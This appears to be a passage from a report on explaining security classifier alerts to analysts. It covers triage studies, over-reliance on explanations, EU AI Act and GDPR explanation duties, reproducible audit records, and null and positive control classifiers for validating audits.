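Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing analysts a recommendation based on this threshold. They first calibrate the confidence scores, which means adjusting them so that about 80% of alerts with a score of 0.8 are attacks. They compared three interfaces on flows from UNSW-NB15, with a fixed rule in place of an analyst in each case:

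| Model | Simulated interface and rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Verdict only, escalate at 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw confidence, escalate at 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated confidence, escalate at 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Verdict only, escalate at 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
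| Random forest | Raw confidence, escalate at 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated confidence, escalate at 0.09 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The calculation is a good argument for setting thresholds by cost, but it doesn't measure how people respond to a display. The simulated analysts always obey the recommendation, so most of the gain probably comes from the lower threshold, which an operator could set without changing the interface. Raw confidence looks harmful only because the researchers assumed that analysts who see it will escalate nothing below 0.7. Even then, the total cost for the random forest fell slightly. The proposed interface also has a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts with scores between 0.45 and 0.55, but it has no effect here because the 0.09 threshold already escalates them.

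Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners to measure missed attacks, false alarms and decision time under the three interfaces. The study has not been run yet, so the effect on analysts is unknown.

### When the explanation accompanies a wrong alert

According to the review of research outside security in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely too much on AI advice. They reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. By that standard, an explanation that points to a suspicious script inside a PDF should help more than one that gives byte entropy a high score. The analyst can open the script and read it, but knowing that byte entropy mattered to the classifier leaves most of the investigation still to do.

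*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, without judging its content. When the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. If the same holds for analysts, a SOC that chose its explanation tool by a satisfaction survey could end up with the one that leads analysts to miss the most classifier mistakes.

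Nyre-Yu and colleagues summarise their earlier study of spam detection, whose participants came from a broader population than analysts. Participants often agreed with the model whatever explanation they saw, and the number of features shown made no significant difference to how often they agreed. This suggests that the explanations did little to make people question the model, but the summary doesn't separate agreement with right verdicts from agreement with wrong ones.

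A faithful explanation can make a false alarm more convincing. Some of the alerts explained by *PROVEX*, a system for explaining alerts about computer activity, were for rare but harmless events, including unusual behaviour by a maintenance process. The explanations correctly showed which connections the detector had flagged as unusual. An analyst who recognised the maintenance work could use this to dismiss the alert, as the paper suggests, but another might take the highlighted connections as evidence of an attack. The researchers ran no formal user study, so they can't say which is more common.

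Analysts could record a judgement before they see the classifier's verdict, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Singh and colleagues caution that such methods may make people rely on the AI too little, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust it. The extra step also takes time, which matters to a team with a long queue of alerts.

None of the studies of security staff described here compares decisions on wrong alerts with and without an explanation. An operator could run this comparison on old cases whose true outcome is known from later investigation. Analysts would judge a mix of right and wrong verdicts, with explanations for a random half. If they accept 50% of wrong verdicts without explanations and 70% with them, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 90 decisions on wrong verdicts in each group. It would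 take more if a few analysts made all the decisions, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. The Sandia team promoted 17 alerts in 79 days, so a test on new events would take far too long.

### Which methods have analysts tried?

Most of the studies used SHAP or similar lists of features, and the only one on live alerts used TreeSHAP.

| Study | Explanation shown | Participants | Alerts | Comparison without an explanation |
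|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues | TreeSHAP | 11 working analysts | Live | No |
| Eriksson and Grov | SHAP and LIME | 10 SOC staff | Prepared examples | Yes, but only in interviews |
| Mink and colleagues | Descriptions of four kinds | 18 practitioners, 2 of them analysts | Examples | No |
| Rastogi and colleagues (interviews) | Sample dashboards and written explanations | 24 working analysts | Examples | No |
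| Singh and colleagues | SHAP | 13 non-analysts | Public datasets | No |
| Rajhans | Counterfactuals and three other styles | 12 analysts, 12 students | Simulated | No |

Of the three methods, only counterfactual explanation was tested in these studies for its effect on analysts' accuracy, and that test used simulated alerts and templated recommendations. None of the studies tested gradient saliency on analysts. The nearest evidence is Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog-breed classifiers, where people who saw SmoothGrad maps were more doubtful of faulty models but did not reject them. Results for SHAP don't automatically apply to gradient saliency, because a saliency score measures something different from a SHAP value, even when both appear in the same kind of bar chart.

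None of them tested permutation importance either. It would be an odd choice for someone deciding on a single alert, but it could suit maintainers better. The Sandia interviews included a request for each feature's importance to the model as a whole, and many of the Norwegian interviewees wanted to understand the model behind the alert. Neither group tried such a ranking, so it is unknown whether one would help them find a classifier's mistakes.

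## What do law and audit practice require, and what should an audit record contain?

Neither user studies nor the law establishes which explanation a security team should use. The European Union's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require explanations of some automated decisions, but neither names gradient saliency, permutation importance, counterfactual search, SHAP or any other method. Many security classifiers also fall outside the strictest parts of both laws.

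### When is a threat detector high-risk?

The AI Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including as a safety component of critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies. A detector that only looks for intrusions falls outside this category because, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended solely for cybersecurity "should not qualify as safety components".

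The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on draft guidelines, applies this to electricity. A monitor that searches a grid's communication networks for malware, independently of the systems that control the grid, is not high-risk. A system that finds anomalies in the grid's operating data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. But another example on the page, a system that finds anomalies in operating data for a human operator to check, is listed as not high-risk. The two descriptions overlap, so the owner of such a detector can't tell from the examples alone whether it is high-risk.

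Annex III also covers some uses in employment. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, a law firm's commentary, describes monitoring workers' performance or behaviour as likely to be high-risk. A detector that scores employees as possible insider threats could therefore be high-risk, while a scanner for malicious attachments probably isn't.

An AI system can also enter the high-risk class through the product safety laws listed in Annex I. The exemption for cybersecurity seems less certain to apply here. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that the draft guidance treats AI used for cybersecurity as potentially in scope. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, defines a safety component as one that serves to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and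 safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. An intrusion detector inside a networked insulin pump might meet this definition if it could block a legitimate command and harm the patient. For the detector to fall into the class, the pump would also have to require a third-party safety assessment.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors retrain malware classifiers often, so which updates count as significant changes will matter a great deal to them.

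### What the AI Act asks for

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. Four articles bear most directly on explanation:

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system must be able to log relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime | Whether the log includes explanations |
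| 13, transparency | Deployers must be able to interpret the output, and need instructions that state the system's accuracy and limitations | Which explanation method, if any, the provider supplies |
| 14, human oversight | The people in charge must be able to interpret the output, guard against over-reliance, and override or stop the system | Whether an explanation display achieves this |
| 86, individual decisions | A person whom a decision significantly affects can ask the deployer for the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The form and detail of the answer |

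Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An attack may be discovered after that, so a SOC may want to keep them longer.

Article 86 is narrower than the table suggests, because it covers only decisions based on the high-risk systems in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure. A worker flagged by an insider-threat detector could use it if the employer's decision had serious enough effects, but a person affected by a high-risk grid detector could not. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the 2026 regulation did not postpone it. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

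The European Union's amendments give its AI Office authority over many systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company, so a vendor that built a prompt-injection detector on its own language model may face closer supervision. The office can order operators to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and can appoint outside auditors. The wording of that requirement is broad enough for engineers to answer with documents or test results instead of attributions.

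### What counts as "meaningful information"

The GDPR applies to personal data whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, for example where a contract requires the decision, but people can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

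The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness too low. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied even suggested that her credit was very good.

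An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to each factor and a year of other scores computed in the same way. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that the customer can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it.

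The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful to the calculation that was performed, so a plausible account of a different calculation would not be enough. The ruling holds that if the real assessment differed from the result the agency had communicated, the agency must explain the difference.

The ruling also comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. That test doesn't require the closest counterfactual, or more than one. For File A, the statement that an entropy below 0.333 would have cancelled the alert has the right form but leaves out the build-tool marker. An explanation might therefore satisfy a court and still omit the shortcut an auditor is looking for.

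A company can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the supervisory authority or court the information it wants to protect, and that body weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The ruling does not settle how to balance the interests in a particular case, or address details that could help someone evade a detector.

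The GDPR gives data protection rights to people, not companies, so it does not help a company when a scanner quarantines its installer. Someone locked out of their account by a fraud detector has a much stronger claim. Having an analyst approve every verdict may not take the decision outside Article 22. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

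In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has published voluntary guidance. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that a system should give reasons for its output, that users should be able to understand those reasons, that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output (faithfulness), and that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for. The institute's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Neither document requires a particular method, so an auditor cannot cite either as a rule that makes a SHAP chart proof of legal compliance.

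### A record that someone else can rerun

An explanation is useful as evidence only if another person can reproduce it, and that takes more than a saved chart. For example, the explanation of File A changes with the baseline, and whether its score triggers an alert depends on the threshold. If the operator raised the alert threshold from a probability of 0.5 to 0.98, File A would pass with the same attributions.

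The record below combines the results for File A from earlier sections. The administrative details are invented and marked as such. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents. In practice, the code changes if any part of the file changes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | Compared with a typical benign file, File A's alert depended most on the build-tool marker |
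| Model | Version 1.4, parameter fingerprint 7c1e… (invented) |
| Input | File fingerprint 93ab…, feature extractor 2.0 (invented); entropy 0.9, suspicious imports 0.5, marker 1 |
| Output and threshold | Raw score 3.4, probability 0.97; alert at a raw score of 0 or more |
| Baseline | Typical benign file: entropy 0.6, imports 0.1, marker 0; raw score −2.2 |
| Method and settings | Integrated gradients on the raw score, 50 points; software version 3.2 (invented) |
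| Result | Entropy 1.8, imports 0.8, marker 3.0; the total of 5.6 equals the difference in score |
| Check across a dataset | Permutation importance on equal numbers of copies of File A and the benign file; metric: rise in error rate; 20 shuffles, seed 17 (invented); marker about 25 percentage points, other features 0 |
| Follow-up tests | File A without the marker: score 0.4, still an alert. Without the marker and with imports at 0.29: score −0.02, no alert. Benign file with the marker: score 0.8, an alert |
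| Auditor and access | J. Example, access to parameters (invented) |
| Viewed before action | Analyst 12 opened the attribution at 10:42 and quarantined the file at 10:45 on 3 November 2026 (invented) |
| Result of investigation | Not yet known (invented) |

The follow-up tests show that removing the marker would not have cancelled this alert, which the attribution alone could not reveal. The last row stays open until someone investigates the file itself.

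The record needs both the original file and its feature values, because a new version of the feature extractor may turn the same file into different numbers. It also needs the version of the explanation software. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used version 0.9.0 of Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks. It reported 50% accuracy for a step that should have separated two sets of examples perfectly. They traced this to a fault in how that version computed accuracy, which the current code computes correctly.

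If a method uses random numbers, the record should give the seed, so that another person can repeat the run, and the spread of results over several seeds, because the result from a single seed may not be typical. The auditor can test the record by giving it to a colleague who has not seen the original work. When Rahman and colleagues rescored ten of their classifiers in a later run, all 280 measured effects were identical.

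Rajhans recommends logging which explanations an analyst viewed before acting, and regards the log as evidence of due diligence. This overstates its value, because the log shows only that the explanation was on the screen. It would still help establish whether an explanation could have influenced a decision, since the analysts at Sandia rarely opened theirs. Also recording the analyst's first judgement would show whether the decision changed after the explanation was viewed.

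The record should also include the pass/fail rule, which the auditor should write before running the test. Rahman and colleagues put their rules into the analysis code before each test and published fingerprints of the later rules. They caution that a fingerprint identifies the text of a rule but does not prove when someone wrote it. To show that the rule predates the test, an auditor can send the fingerprint to the client or a third party before the test begins. The record should include failed checks too, since a reader who sees only the successful ones can't judge how hard the auditor searched for a favourable result.

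### Would the audit notice if there were nothing to find?

An auditor can test an audit procedure on classifiers built for the purpose. To make a null classifier, the auditor shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a model as usual. The model can't have learned to recognize malicious inputs, so the auditor should not conclude that it has. To make a positive control, the auditor trains a classifier to detect one known target and checks that the procedure finds it.

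In a November 2026 study, Rahman and colleagues applied both ideas to classifiers for melanoma, a skin cancer. Their audit used an image generator with controls for seven features that doctors check, such as pigmentation and visible blood vessels. They moved one control from 0 to 1, kept the other settings fixed and measured how much the classifier's raw score changed.

The first version of the audit failed its own rule because one positive control was faulty. The control classifier was meant to detect a blue-white veil over the skin, and it was trained to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil labels from the quarter with the lowest. But hardly any images showed a veil, and the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label, compared with 1.22 in the label for blood vessels. The classifier apparently learned the features that accompanied the veil label,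 and the audit reported them.

The researchers then paired images that differed strongly in one feature but had similar labels for the other six. The audit found the right target in all 16 controls trained on such pairs. Because the labels came from the same model that supplied the generator's labels, the researchers repeated the test with labels from a separately trained model. The audit again found the right target in all 12 controls, which covered three features. The fourth feature had too few pairs to test.

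They compared the audit with concept activation vectors, which test whether a classifier's score rises along the direction that represents a feature inside the network, and with a regression that relates the score to features measured in real images. The last column gives the average rank correlation between results for classifiers that differed only in random seed.

| Method | Matched controls in which it found the target | Correlation between seeds |
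|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| Concept activation vectors | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| Regression | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |

Regression was the most stable method and found every target, but its results for the real melanoma classifiers differed considerably from the audit's. It gave blood vessels the largest weight in all six of the main classifiers, while adjusting the blood-vessel control raised their scores by only 0.29 on average, compared with 2.77 for pigmentation. The researchers conclude that "stability alone does not show validity".

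This does not prove that the regression was wrong, because the blood-vessel knob also weakened other features, and a later analysis suggested that this hid part of the classifiers' response. But the regression's high stability could not show which method was more accurate. Its perfect score on the controls is also less impressive than it looks, because regression's main weakness is correlated features, and pairing the images removed most of that correlation.

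### Eighteen classifiers trained on shuffled labels

Rahman and colleagues began with one null classifier. Its largest effect was 0.023 times the median for the melanoma classifiers, far below their limit of 0.25, so it appeared to confirm the audit. But its scores barely varied at all. They had a standard deviation of 0.12 on real images, against 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each effect by the classifier's own spread:

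scaled effect = change in raw score / standard deviation of raw scores on real inputs

The ratio then rose to 0.47, above the limit. They trained 17 more null classifiers and found further problems. Their significance test found a positive effect in 13% of the combinations of null classifier, feature and set of starting images. Four of the 18 null classifiers would have qualified as pigmentation detectors under the rule for recognising a positive control. Pigmentation had the largest effect of any feature in 11 of the 18.

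Some of the significant results were correct. A network can respond to a darker image without having learned that dark patches indicate cancer. The test treated each generated series of images as a separate piece of evidence, so it could show that a particular model responded, but not that the response came from training on melanoma labels.

A comparison with the null classifiers addresses that question. The average scaled effect of pigmentation was 1.01 for the six main melanoma classifiers and 0.23 for the null ones. The melanoma average also exceeded the null classifiers' 95th percentile, 0.88. If R null classifiers produce k effects at least as large as the one under test, the estimated probability of such a result by chance is

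(k + 1) / (R + 1)

With 18 null classifiers, the p-value can't fall below 1/19, or 0.053. An auditor needs at least 19 to reach 0.05 and at least 99 to reach 0.01.

The researchers also measured how far the target stood out from the other features:

margin = (effect of the target − largest other effect) / standard deviation of raw scores

This measure separated 23 of the 24 positive controls for three features from all the null classifiers. It did not work for the fourth feature, whose margins were close to zero. The measure was devised after the earlier results were known, so it needs testing on new classifiers.

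### Control classifiers for malware and network traffic

The design doesn't transfer directly to security data. Flows from the same attack campaign are nearly identical, so if an auditor shuffles labels flow by flow, near-copies get opposite labels and the model may learn to give everything roughly the same score. Its attributions would be tiny for a reason unrelated to the quality of the audit. Shuffling labels by whole campaign avoids this but requires many campaigns. With five malicious and five benign groups of flows, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, and 26 of them leave at least eight groups with their correct label. About one null classifier in ten would be trained on mostly correct labels, so the auditor should check that each null classifier performs close to chance on the real task.

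The expected result for a null classifier depends on the explanation method. Permutation importance should be close to zero for every feature on new, balanced data, since no feature helps a model that has learned nothing useful. Gradients need not be small, because the model still computes a score from its inputs. Large gradients in a null classifier are therefore no reason to reject the method, but they show that a large gradient is not by itself evidence of a learned sign of malice. The auditor could also mix explanations from null classifiers with those from the real classifier and test whether expert reviewers find them equally convincing.

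Positive controls need the same care with related features. To test whether an audit can detect reliance on the build-tool marker, the auditor could train a classifier to recognise the marker using pairs of files that differ in the marker but have similar entropy, imports and malware labels. A dataset made only of copies of File A and the typical benign file has no such pairs, because every file with the marker also has higher entropy. The auditor could create them by compiling the same programs with the tool that leaves the marker and with another tool. For network data, the auditor could replay the same traffic from machines with different operating systems. Time-to-live and TCP window size may then change together, in which case the target is the whole group of traces rather than a single field.

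Matched pairs alone would make the test too easy, as the regression's perfect score suggests. The auditor could add a control that applies a known formula to realistic data, such as a score computed from real flow records using only the maximum gap between packets. The mean gap would still be correlated with the maximum gap but would have no effect on the score. Interventional SHAP should therefore give the mean gap no credit. Conditional SHAP will usually give it some, and the auditor can measure how much.

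Software can set a feature in security data to an exact value without an image generator, which is an advantage over skin images. In the melanoma study, the control for pigmentation raised pigmentation by only 3.2 standard deviations but raised the measured veil by 7.2. Editing a real program can also change features other than the intended one, as unpacking does, so the auditor should record every feature that changed.

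An auditor with only query access doesn't have the vendor's training data and settings, which are needed to train control classifiers that match the vendor's classifier. The auditor can train controls on public data such as *EMBER2024*, but this tests the audit procedure on a different detector. If the procedure misses a shortcut planted in that detector, its failure to find one in the vendor's classifier is no evidence that the classifier has none.
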